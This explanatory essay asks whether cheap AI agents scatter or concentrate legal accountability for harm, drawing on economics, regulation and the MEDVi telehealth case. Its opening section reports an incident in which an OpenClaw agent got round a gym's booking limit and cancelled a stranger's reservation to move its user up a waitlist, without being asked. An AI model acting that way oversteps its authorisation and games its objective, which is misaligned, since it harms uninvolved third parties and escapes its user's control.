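# Do cheap AI agents scatter or concentrate accountability for harm?

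## What accountability requires and who stands behind an agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as sending messages, buying things or changing data, mostly without a person approving each step. Agents may let one or two people run an operation that once needed a company with managers, lawyers and compliance staff. When a large company harms somebody, the victim usually has an obvious party to pursue. But a one-person business running on rented software is hard to find and often short of money. Accountability for harm might therefore scatter among many such businesses, or it might concentrate on the few companies whose models, platforms and payment systems they all use.

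An Australian case from August 2026 did trivial damage but involved nearly all the relevant parties. A man called Andrew asked OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act on websites, calendars and email, to book his gym classes. The agent found a way past the gym's limit on how far ahead members could book. According to the retelling in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that the booking system ran no authorisation checks on cancelling other people's reservations, and that it had tried this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. He asked it to put the person back, but it could not, according to the fullest account, Information Age's *AI agent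 hacks gym to book workout*.

The story rests largely on what Andrew told ABC News, and many readers were suspicious because he works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, published a notice about the incident, but it relays the ABC report without independently confirming it. Accounts also differ on the harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that the agent bumped someone from the class itself, while ASD and Information Age both describe a lost place on a waiting list. These doubts do not change who the parties were.

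| Role | What the party does | In the gym case |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops an AI model and offers it to others | Reportedly Anthropic, which makes the Claude models |
| Agent provider | Turns a model into a working agent | OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger created |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work in its own business | Andrew (for errands, in his case) |
| User | Gives the agent a particular task | Andrew again |
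| Platform | Runs a service that others must go through to act | The gym's booking system |
| Third party | Suffers harm without having a contract with those who built or ran the agent | The person who was first on the waitlist |

Andrew fills two of these roles, as does anyone who works alone. A model provider that sells its own agent also has more than one role. There is often a cloud company behind the model too. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes this arrangement as a supply chain that no single entity controls from end to end, and concludes that a regulator who puts the full burden on any one party will make that party liable for things outside its knowledge and control.

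### Four questions that can have four answers

Accountability exists when an injured person can find somebody who owes a duty, who must explain what happened, and whom a court or regulator can force to pay or stop. That involves four questions: who the victim can find, who owes a legal duty, who can pay, and who could have prevented the harm.

The first requirement is finding who was responsible. We know about Andrew because he talked to a journalist. The person at the top of the waitlist would have seen, at most, that their place was gone, and might have blamed a glitch. The booking company might have been able to trace the cancellation to Andrew's account, but no report establishes this. Anthropic and Steinberger are easy to find, but the victim would have had no reason to look for them.

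Duty is the least settled of the four, and the law on it needs its own section. The gym presumably had a contract with the customer who lost the place, but Andrew and the businesses behind his agent did not.

Compensating someone for a lost place on a gym waitlist would take very little money. But if a two-person concierge business had run the same agent for a few hundred clients, and the agent had deleted a medical clinic's appointment list, the two owners might well be unable to pay for the loss. Anthropic could easily pay, but it would have had the least to do with the instruction that led to the deletion.

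Almost everyone involved could have prevented the harm. Adding the missing authorisation check looks like the most direct fix, and Niusha Shafiabady, an IT professor at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that such fragile infrastructure was the "real risk". She also faulted OpenClaw for giving a model tools and access without strong guardrails. Steinberger replied that any comparable software could have done the same, and that the latest models from the top laboratories "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour", which shifts attention to the model. Andrew could have insisted on approving each action. ASD likewise addressed its advice to several groups, saying that individuals should keep agents to low-risk tasks and review what they do, online services should expect agents to find flaws quickly, and software developers should scan their code and authenticate their users.

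So Andrew was the person the public could identify, Anthropic had the most money, and the most obvious defect was in the booking software. A victim with a serious loss would have had to choose among them or pursue them all.

Accountability scatters when a victim or regulator must reach more parties, and weaker ones, to remedy or prevent the same harm, and it concentrates when fewer, stronger parties are enough.

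### The two predictions

The first argument that cheap agents scatter accountability is that they could replace large companies with many small ones, which are harder to regulate. A travel company with two thousand employees has a head office, records, and directors who must answer letters. One inspection covers the conduct of the whole staff. If a thousand two-person businesses take over the same trade, each with its own agent, instructions and plugins, no inspectorate can visit them all. Many will keep poor records, and some will close before anyone complains. A victim who finds the right business may win a judgment that it can't pay.

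Each of those thousand businesses also has a chain of other parties behind it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells the agent to organise project materials and send an update. The agent sends confidential information to the wrong group. The fault might lie in the vague instruction, the agent's planning, the plugin that fetched the documents or the configuration that allowed the message to be sent. The law does not cover every party in the chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the outside companies that make agents' tools, which are central to what agents can do, often count as neither model providers nor system providers under the EU's AI Act. Responsibility is even harder to assign when agents trigger one another's actions, because it then spreads across several owners and designers, a problem that *Agents of Chaos*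 (2026) raises from its own case studies.

The opposite prediction rests on the fact that the same thousand businesses rent their agents from the same few suppliers. One model provider may, in effect, train most of the agents that replace the travel trade's booking clerks, whereas no single employer ever trained all the clerks. Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that a systematic flaw in a model reaches every deployment at once, which engineers call common-mode failure, unless something downstream catches it. This is because the model merges much of the judgment that an institution would spread over several people into a single set of weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour).

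Repairing a model should protect people as widely as a flaw in it would expose them. If a provider trains its model to refuse to cancel strangers' bookings, this protects every gym from every customer of that model, including customers unknown to regulators. On this view, the regulator's job is easier than it was in the age of large firms, because a handful of companies with money, lawyers and technical staff supply the models for the whole trade. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though Lior would also assign some to companies that host and deploy models when their choices contribute to the harm.

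Both predictions can be right because they address different questions. The prediction that accountability will scatter is mostly about whether people who are harmed can find the deployer and be compensated. The concentration prediction is mostly about prevention, and it holds only if providers have a legal duty to use the power they hold and deployers actually go through them. A business that runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing involvement, partly bypasses the providers.

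### Many hands and the nearest human

Political theorists recognized much of this problem before AI agents existed. In 1980 Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual responses were to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the group as a whole, and Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He thought it was better to ask what each person caused and whether they acted willingly.

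The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996, making it the first of four barriers to accountability. The others are the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the software industry's use of terms of service to disclaim responsibility for products it owns. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) restates all four for machine learning. The gym case involves at least the first two, many hands and a bug, and any headline about an agent "going rogue" blames the computer.

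The many-hands problem seems to excuse less than *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) claims. The paper argues that because neither an agent's developers nor the user who prompted it can predict what it will do, neither can be responsible. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, dealt with the excuse of ignorance in large organisations. An executive need not have foreseen a particular subordinate's specific act to be responsible, because some patterns of fault are common enough that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. ASD's notice identifies one such pattern in agents, "specification gaming", in which an agent reaches its objective through a loophole its user never intended, and the agency had warned about it in earlier guidance. Although nobody could have predicted that this agent would strike this person off this list, those who build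 agents for a living, at least, could have foreseen that an agent with broad access might take some shortcut at a stranger's expense.

Thompson also suggests describing the outcome more narrowly. There may be no individual who is responsible for "the oil spill", but it is possible to name people who skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, "an agent hacked a gym" can be narrowed to "the booking system let one customer cancel another's place", which leads to a particular software company.

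Blame also tends to fall in the wrong place. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term for a human who absorbs responsibility for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, but here the human takes the damage and the system stays intact. Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which newspapers reported as human error. Operators did make it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also spent weeks ignoring a filter that kept clogging.

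Singhal argues that frontier AI reverses this pattern. When a model misbehaves, people blame the model, "in explanation if not in law", and overlook those who trained it and set its limits. Both patterns could occur in one incident, with the public blaming the AI while the injured party's lawyer pursues whoever typed the instruction.

Thompson wrote about the problem of many hands in large organisations, which he thought usually did the most serious damage. Inside an organisation all the hands share an employer, so a victim who cannot tell which clerk made the mistake can still sue the company. When a one-person firm uses a cheap agent, it is clear which human ran the agent, but the other hands belong to separate businesses, linked by terms of service, with nobody in charge of them all. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that a chain of command eases the many-hands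 problem in human organisations and that systems of several agents have no equivalent. The paper is about software, but the companies behind the software have no common superior either.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) warns that when software displaces a group of workers, it can also displace the accountability they bore. A human assistant who noticed that the system let anyone cancel anyone else's booking might have tried it, but would have known that they could lose their job.

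The low cost of agents matters separately from size. Few people would have paid a hacker to move them up one place on a gym waitlist. Once looking for flaws costs almost nothing, agents will probably find them while running ordinary errands, and many of the resulting harms will be too small for any one victim to pursue.

A sole owner is an unusual crumple zone. An employee who takes the blame for a machine usually has an employer who pays the damages, but the owner of a one-person firm does not. The owner is also easier to blame fairly than the operators at Three Mile Island, because the owner chose the agent, gave it access and decided how much to approve. How unfair the blame is depends on how much control the model provider and agent provider left to the owner. Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands was to appoint named overseers, who would watch how the organisation works and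 take the blame if they failed to. In a one-person firm, the overseer would be the person who needs overseeing, so any separate overseer has to come from outside.

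## Whether cheap agents make firms smaller

The prediction that accountability will scatter depends on cheap agents making firms smaller. An agent can do work that a business used to hire people for, but large companies can use agents too, and economic theory doesn't settle who gains more. The data so far show a boom in one-person businesses, but not that they are taking much trade from large ones. The boom's link to AI is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

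### Make or buy

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist, when an owner could in principle contract out every task. He answered in *The Nature of the Firm* that using a market adds costs to the price, because somebody has to find a supplier, agree terms and check the work. Economists call these transaction costs. A firm does a task itself when that costs less than the outside price plus the transaction costs.

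Suppose a travel company can process refund claims with its own staff for 100 a day. A contractor charges 80, but finding, contracting and checking the contractor costs another 30, so the company keeps the task. If agents take over most of the searching and checking, the 30 might fall to 10. Buying then costs 90, and the company closes its refunds desk. But if the company also uses agents at the refunds desk and cuts the in-house cost from 100 to 75, it keeps the task. The contractor presumably has agents too. If they bring its price down from 80 to 60, buying costs 70 and the company outsources the task. Cheap agents could therefore lead firms to buy either more or less from outside, depending on how far each of the three costs falls.

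Firm size matters for accountability because a firm's boundary roughly marks what one owner answers for. A customer whose refund is botched has one company to pursue if the seller handles refunds itself, but two if it has outsourced them. The customer has never seen the contract between those two companies.

Headcount is a separate matter, because a company can keep handling refunds itself without employing anyone to do it. In *AI and the American Workforce* (2026), her testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, the labour economist Liya Palagashvili suggests that AI may lower the "minimum efficient scale" of some knowledge work, meaning the smallest size at which a business can produce competitively. In an interview for the Hoover Institution (2026), she gave the example of a consultant who used to need colleagues to make slides, edit copy and do research. If AI tools can do those jobs, the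 consultant can leave the firm and work alone.

A firm may have few staff because it buys nearly everything from others, or because one person does nearly everything with software. In the first case a victim may face a long chain of suppliers, while in the second the victim can pursue one owner and the companies behind the software.

### Small firms, giant firms or both

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, consider markets in which agents search, negotiate and transact on people's behalf at a small fraction of today's cost. If transaction costs fell to nothing and in-house costs did not change, Coase's reason for firms to exist would disappear. But when every buyer's agent can send a thousand enquiries, sellers may be overwhelmed and may respond by making their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues treat the net effect on welfare as an open empirical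 question.

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) makes a more specific case for small firms. When many suppliers have to work together, each pair may need its own arrangement, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of suppliers. Ten suppliers form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If they all connect to one shared protocol instead, a hundred suppliers need only a hundred connections. Klein and Wieczorek expect this to produce an hourglass shape, with a personalised interface for the customer at the top, a thin standard protocol in the middle, and many specialised agents competing for work at the bottom.

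The hourglass argument holds only if the cost of checking a job rises more slowly than the number of suppliers involved. When a job passes through six suppliers, somebody has to check each piece of work and whether the pieces fit together. If every new combination needs its own tests, large firms become attractive again. Klein and Wieczorek also list the allocation of blame among the costs that could cancel the saving, and they expect work to move back into large organisations if liability centralises. Firm size and the legal rules described in later sections may therefore influence each other.

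Even where small suppliers flourish, the companies they depend on might grow. Training models and running cloud computing have large economies of scale, and Klein and Wieczorek think these businesses could become winner-take-most. They also expect some markets to become "bimodal", with dominant platforms at one end and very many small specialists at the other. That would scatter the deployers and concentrate the intermediaries. Klein and Wieczorek founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for this kind of system, so they have a commercial interest in markets taking this shape.

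The possibility that agents will make firms larger gets its clearest treatment from Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind. They distinguish competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others. Their worked example starts from a familiar trade-off. Output per worker rises at first as a firm grows, because people can specialise, and then falls, because they spend more and more effort keeping one another informed. It peaks at a firm size of

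$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1$$

where $m^*$ is the number of workers, $c$ is their average coordination and 1.75 reflects the gains from specialising. Competence does not appear in the formula. More competent workers produce more at every firm size, but they leave the best size where it was. Coordination changes it a great deal. At $c = 0.75$, the value for ordinary specialists in the example, the best size is 6. At 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. Once $c$ reaches 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker, and only the size of the market limits its growth.

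Imas and colleagues call this formula a little "ad hoc" and go on to a more general model. In one scenario, firms first shrink as AI becomes more competent, because a human manager can do more with agents. When AI coordination passes the threshold, the market suddenly tips towards a giant AI firm. Later that firm shrinks, because fewer agents are enough to supply everyone. They stress that these results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

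Copies of one model might well coordinate better than people do, because they share the same weights, can hand over their complete working state, and have no careers of their own to pursue. At present, though, they coordinate rather badly. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which systems of several agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, but the paper also cites a more recent observation by OpenAI researchers, who had thousands of agents working on open mathematical problems, that in training such agents easily settle into working separately instead of dividing up the labour. If this is still true, the forces that shrink firms are taking effect sooner than the force that enlarges them.

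The workers in this model can be people or AI agents, so a large firm might consist of two owners and ten thousand agents. Accountability would be concentrated, because a victim would have one firm to pursue, but official statistics might record that firm as a business with no employees.

### The boom in one-person businesses

The number of one-person businesses was growing long before AI agents were available. According to the Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025), the number of American businesses without employees grew by an average of 2.7% a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 1.1% for businesses with employees. Growth was fastest in 2021 and 2022, at 4.9% and 4.7%. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 2022, and growth slowed to 2.1% in 2023. Taxi and limousine services added nearly 122,000 businesses without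 employees that year, about a fifth of the net increase, and chatbots had little to do with that growth.

These counts lag by years. In May 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) was still citing figures for 2023, so anyone looking for an effect of agents needs more recent data. Researchers usually turn to applications for an Employer Identification Number, a tax number that an American business needs before it can hire anyone, and generally before it can borrow or buy insurance in its own name. The Census Bureau flags the applications that look likely to lead to hiring. Researchers treat the rest as one-person businesses, though some will hire staff later and others will never open.

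Nasdaq (2026), the stock exchange operator, found that the rise in applications since early 2025 came almost entirely from this solo group. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* puts the increase at more than 20%, while applications from likely employers stayed largely flat. Nasdaq links the surge to AI mainly because it coincided with the arrival of better coding agents. Just under half of the growth came from industries that use a lot of AI, such as technology, finance and professional services.

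Taxes may explain some of it. Axios notes that changes in tax policy pushed people who sell on sites such as Etsy and eBay to register as businesses. The official definitions may magnify the effect. In its January 2026 release, the Census Bureau (2026) removed applications associated with internet sales from the likely-employer series and revised the whole series to match, so anyone who now calculates the solo figure by subtraction will count those sellers as solo. Likely-employer applications may not be flat, either. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in Fortune that the Bank of America Institute found a rise of 15.1% in the year to January 2026, though this may only reflect which months are compared.

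It is also unclear how many applications turn into working businesses. The Richmond Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, points out that applications have historically moved closely with openings of new workplaces. But the official count of openings covers only workplaces with staff, so the relationship might not hold in a boom of people who hire nobody. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) defines a business "formation" as the point when a firm first owes payroll tax, so a sole owner with no employees could trade for ten years without being counted.

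### How far AI is the cause

Palagashvili's comparison of sectors gives better evidence of the cause. She compared solo applications in sectors with heavy AI use (professional services, information, education, and finance and insurance) with those in construction and wholesale trade. The two groups had moved roughly together since 2015, but from the first quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2026, solo applications rose 26.8% in the AI-heavy sectors and fell 0.4% in the other two. Applications from likely employers in the AI-heavy sectors fell 6.4%. Neither group includes retail, so the comparison should exclude most online sellers.

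She then checked the result against the Current Population Survey, which interviews about 60,000 American households a month. The number of self-employed people without employees rose 20% between 2022–2023 and 2025 in the ten occupations most exposed to AI, and hardly changed in the ten least exposed. The survey is a useful check because a new tax rule might make existing freelancers file a form but shouldn't change what they tell an interviewer.

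Palagashvili says the pattern is descriptive and doesn't rule out other shocks to particular sectors. Steven Davis, the economist who interviewed her for the Hoover Institution, suggested remote work as one possibility, since it took off in many of the same sectors that are AI-heavy. Remote work had already made companies more used to buying from freelancers. The shift is also modest so far. Among management analysts, the occupation closest to consulting, the share working for themselves without staff rose from 5.6% to 7.0%.

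*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tries to isolate AI's effect using the records of more than 12 million firms registered in China between 2021 and 2024. It maps the firms onto hexagons of about five square kilometres and labels a hexagon "high-AI" if anybody there filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. It then compares how high-AI hexagons and other hexagons in the same city changed after ChatGPT's release. This difference-in-differences design removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally.

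High-AI hexagons gained roughly five more new firms per quarter than the others. Cai and colleagues estimate that this added about 51,000 firms a quarter nationwide, or 6.0% of all new firms. Small firms, those with less than one million yuan of registered capital, accounted for the entire increase, and the number of new large firms fell. New firms also had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams. Experienced founders started smaller companies after ChatGPT's release than they had before, which fits the idea that the best size for a new business had dropped.

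Several checks support this reading. The two kinds of neighbourhood followed similar paths before ChatGPT's release, and the effect largely vanished when the researchers defined the groups by patents unrelated to AI. The effect therefore isn't simply a result of inventive neighbourhoods attracting founders. But a local patent from 2015 is a very indirect sign that a new shop or agency nearby uses AI. China also dropped most of its strict COVID controls within weeks of the release, and the design controls for a recovery that lifted a whole city equally but not for one that favoured the districts where technology companies cluster.

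Trends outside the United States make a purely American explanation, such as a tax change, less likely. Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank (2026) report in *The age of the solopreneur*, written for the payments company Stripe, that business registrations since 2017 have risen by roughly 40% in Australia, 70% in Finland and 80% in France, and that the rise accelerated markedly in 2025. Much of that rise must predate useful AI.

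None of these studies records whether a particular new firm uses AI, let alone what for. However, *2026 New Business Formation* (Terrazas, 2026) reports that 60% of new business owners in a survey of 1,051 founders by the payroll company Gusto had used AI to help launch. That use could range from an agent that runs the accounts to a chatbot that suggested a name. There is also weak evidence from existing startups. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* cites an analysis by the financial firm Citadel, in which the median seed-stage startup went from five employees to four in early 2023. That was one quarter after ChatGPT appeared, which is very fast for a new tool to change hiring, and Citadel noted that interest rates were rising at the time.

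The Chinese records also stop at the end of 2024, so they mostly reflect the effect of chatbots that draft text and code on request. Agents that work for hours without supervision came into wide use later. Only the American application figures extend well into that period, and they are the weakest evidence of causation. The data seem good enough to say that generative AI probably helped more people start very small businesses, but nobody has shown how much agents have added.

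### Who reaches the top

*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examined 160,143 launches between April 2020 and July 2025 on Product Hunt, a website where people present new software and users vote on it. Launches rose 40% between 2022 and 2023. By 2025, solo launches had grown nearly 90% more than team launches, and the shift towards solo founders was greatest in categories that teams used to dominate, such as business software and financial technology. A rise in the number of small firms would matter less for accountability if most of them barely traded.

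After ChatGPT's release, teams' share of all products fell by two percentage points, but their share of each day's ten highest-ranked products rose from 50% to 53%, with the largest gains going to teams of five or more. A ranking based on votes and comments around launch day is a crude measure of quality, and a product can launch on Product Hunt without a company behind it. Even so, this is roughly what one would expect if AI can replace the extra people needed to build a first version but is worse at replacing a co-founder's judgement.

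Kim and colleagues also found that 97% of solo launches after ChatGPT had no further update on the site within a year. The figure was already 95.1% before ChatGPT, so AI did little to create this pattern, and some makers may have updated their products without announcing it there. But when one of these products harms someone, there may be no one still maintaining it. Because the number of launches is growing, even an unchanged rate of neglect would leave more neglected software in use.

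Stripe, whose Atlas service helps founders incorporate, has tracked revenue for longer. Carey (2026), in *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, reports that solo founders set up 63% of the standard corporations formed through Atlas in the second quarter of 2026. The median solo startup's revenue in its first six months fell 23% in 2025, while revenue at the top tenth rose 19%. The top tenth earned 61 times the median that year, up from about 34 times four years earlier. After two years, the top tenth of startups with several founders were earning 53% more than the top tenth of solo ones. Among the top 1% of startups without outside investors, the gap was only 5%.

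These businesses are all Stripe customers, and Stripe benefits when more people found companies. If the pattern holds more widely, a small minority of one-person businesses accounts for most of their combined sales. A regulator who could identify that minority would have far fewer firms to watch than the number of applications suggests.

### Counting firms, sales and harm

The number of small firms, their share of sales and their share of potential harm can each change independently. According to the Census Bureau (2025), 30.4 million of the 36.4 million businesses in the United States in 2023 had no employees. These businesses made up about 84% of the total but took in only 3.6% of receipts, or $1.8 trillion of $50.0 trillion. The average business without employees had sales of about $59,000, while the average employer had about $8 million. If every business without employees doubled its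 sales and other businesses' sales stayed the same, the group's share would still be only about 7%.

(The Census Bureau also describes those receipts as 6.4% of gross domestic product. That compares gross sales with a total that counts only the value each business adds, so it makes the sector look larger than it is.)

In 2023 the number of businesses without employees grew, while their revenue shrank relative to the economy, the Census Bureau reports. There are signs that the number of high-earning solo businesses has grown rapidly since then. The Peak, a business newsletter, cites Stripe data in which the number of people earning more than $1 million a year from a one-person business more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Official figures on such businesses need more care because, as Tedeschi and colleagues explain, until 2022 the Census Bureau assumed that any business above a certain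 revenue had employees, and reclassified it as an employer even if its owner said otherwise. When the bureau raised those revenue thresholds, the count of high-earning solo businesses rose sharply, so part of the apparent boom comes from the change in method.

Large companies use AI more than small ones do. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used a Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026 and found that 18% of firms, accounting for 32% of employment, used AI in at least one business function. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used it. Only 2% reported employment reductions. But in the researchers' regressions, building AI into whole business functions was associated with falling employment, while workers' use of AI for individual tasks was not. That could be an early sign of large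 companies keeping up their sales with fewer employees.

The survey covers only businesses with employees, which leaves out the one-person firms central to this debate, and its questions are about AI in general rather than agents. Still, it suggests that much of what agents do will happen inside companies that have lawyers and can pay damages. Even if accountability does scatter among the new firms, that may not be true of most agent activity.

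None of these sources measures potential harm, and sales are a poor stand-in for it. A freelance bookkeeper with $60,000 in sales might give an agent access to the bank accounts of forty clients. The harm the agent could do would depend on how much money was in those accounts and whether anyone had to approve transfers, and tax filings show neither. Before agents, the size of a business's staff limited how many people it could affect in a week, so headcount was a tolerable guide to which businesses an inspector should visit first. Headcount is a much worse guide for a company such as MEDVi, a telehealth startup that reportedly reached 250,000 customers with the founder's brother as its only hire, according to PYMNTS's *The Weekender*.

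## What is lost when a firm has no compliance staff

A company with 250,000 customers would normally employ compliance staff, whose job is to keep it within the law. If a rule forbids misleading drug advertisements, they turn it into a procedure, for example by requiring a reviewer to approve every medical claim before an advertisement runs. The reviewer keeps a record of each decision and the evidence behind it. When a regulator writes, a named person replies. A copywriter who discovers that colleagues are skipping the review can tell a manager or call a hotline.

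The US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges consult when sentencing organisations, recommend a lower fine for a convicted company that had an effective compliance programme. Small organisations may run theirs informally, with the owner training staff in ordinary meetings and monitoring them through "walk-arounds". An owner who relies on agents instead of staff cannot monitor work this way. The nearest substitute is reading the agents' logs, which is tedious and easy to put off.

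### Fixed costs and missing witnesses

Much compliance work costs the same however much a company sells. A reviewer takes as long to check an advertisement whether a thousand people will see it or a million. If a compliance officer costs $150,000 a year, that is 15% of sales for a company that sells $1 million a year, but less than 0.04% for one that sells $400 million.

Actual spending on complying with government rules, though, appears to rise as a share of the wage bill until firms have about 500 employees, and then fall. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2022), the economists Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang estimated this share from employees' occupations and found an average of 1.34%. Very small firms may spend little because the law exempts them from many rules or because they ignore the rules that do apply, and wage data can't separate the two. The estimate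 also leaves out fees to outside lawyers.

Employees outside compliance can also expose wrongdoing they see at work. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. By their count, employees brought about 17% of the cases to light, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, about 7%. If a company consists of two brothers, at most one of them is a potential whistleblower, and he would have to report his brother.

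An agent's log of every message and action may be more complete than any clerk's memory, and a court could order the owner to hand it over. But someone still has to notice that something in the log looks wrong and report it to a regulator, and in a very small firm the owner usually decides how long to keep the log.

### Laws that use size as a proxy for risk

Legislators often exempt small firms from regulations because compliance is expensive for them. American employment law does this by headcount. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal ban on job discrimination, applies to employers with at least 15 employees, and the ban on age discrimination applies to those with at least 20. The right to unpaid family and medical leave starts at 50 employees, and the duty to give notice of mass layoffs starts at 100.

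Headcount is a sensible measure for these laws because they protect the employees themselves. A firm with two employees, for example, cannot carry out the kind of mass layoff that requires advance notice. Headcount makes less sense as a measure when the people at risk are customers or strangers.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, instead sets duties by computing power and revenue. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A ten-person developer above both thresholds would therefore have the same duties as one with five thousand staff. But the law still relies partly on people to report dangers. It protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they do so, and it requires the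 largest developers to give them an anonymous channel. Employees will report fewer dangers under these provisions if a developer automates most of its safety work. SB 53 puts no duties on a business that only rents a model, whatever its sales.

The EU's AI Act mostly sorts AI systems by what they do. Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk regardless of its maker's size, and the company that uses it must assign competent people to oversee it. A firm's size mainly affects which concessions it gets. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) may submit simplified technical documentation. The Act as adopted in 2024 also lets most microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and very modest finances, simplify parts of their quality-management system. For many breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for an SME it is whichever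 is lower. An SME with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €30,000 for such a breach.

The EU's definition of an SME could include companies with very large sales. A company qualifies if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. Two people could sell €400 million a year using rented software and outside suppliers, and still pass the balance-sheet test by owning very little and paying themselves the profits. The concession on fines would be worth little to them, since 3% of €400 million is already €12 million, but they would still qualify for the simplified documentation.

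A threshold based on a firm's number of customers, or on the money and records its agents can access, would reflect potential harm more closely than one based on headcount. But it would be harder to enforce, because a regulator can check headcount against payroll records but would often depend on the firm's own figures for the other measures.

### Two employees and $401 million

MEDVi is the nearest thing so far to a test of what happens when two people sell as much as a large company. The fullest account of the business is a New York Times profile, reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star as *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother)* (2026). Matthew Gallagher started MEDVi from his house in Los Angeles with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. In September 2024 it began selling GLP-1s, weight-loss drugs such as Wegovy. In 2025 it had sales of $401 million and a profit of $65 million,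 and its only full-time employees were Gallagher and his younger brother Elliot. Its older competitor Hims & Hers had sales of $2.4 billion and 2,442 employees, or just under $1 million per employee, compared with about $200 million at MEDVi.

The brothers relied on many other people. Gallagher used AI to write code and website copy, make advertisements and answer customers, but CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, two companies that sell ready-made telehealth operations, handled the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. MEDVi also used contract engineers and media agencies. Some of its customers came through affiliates, outside marketers who earn a fee for each buyer they send. According to the newsletter Health API Guy, one affiliate claimed in court filings that it was bringing MEDVi tens of millions of dollars in revenue a month.

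The lack of an effective reviewer shows most clearly in MEDVi's advertising. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) describes a search of Meta's advertising library that returned more than 5,000 active advertisements, many apparently presented by invented doctors. One was called "Professor Albust Dongledore". The page of another, "Dr. Robert Whitworth", was categorised as an entertainment website and gave an address that doesn't seem to exist. Gallagher told Business Insider that perhaps 30% of the advertising went through affiliates and that MEDVi worked to take down any such advertisements it found. The number of active advertisements fell to roughly 2,800 after Business Insider asked about them, so MEDVi could evidently get many removed quickly once somebody complained.

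By then the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had objected to other marketing. On 20 February 2026 it sent MEDVi a warning letter about its compounded drugs, which a pharmacy mixes itself and which the FDA does not approve. According to Buntz, the two main complaints were that the website suggested MEDVi made the drugs, and that claims such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy" implied the FDA had approved or evaluated them. If MEDVi did not correct the violations, the products could be seized or a court could issue an injunction.

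The FDA announced 30 such letters to telehealth companies, and MEDVi is on the list compiled by Moon, Alkire and Close. On the day it wrote to MEDVi, the FDA also sent Kin Meds a letter with the same two complaints in very similar language, and gave it 15 working days to reply. Some recipients had given little indication of where they were. The address block for Join Josie has an email address but no street address, and the address for Zeuss is the Corporation Trust Center in Delaware, where a registered agent accepts legal papers for other companies. In June the FDA sent 25 more letters to telehealth companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026).

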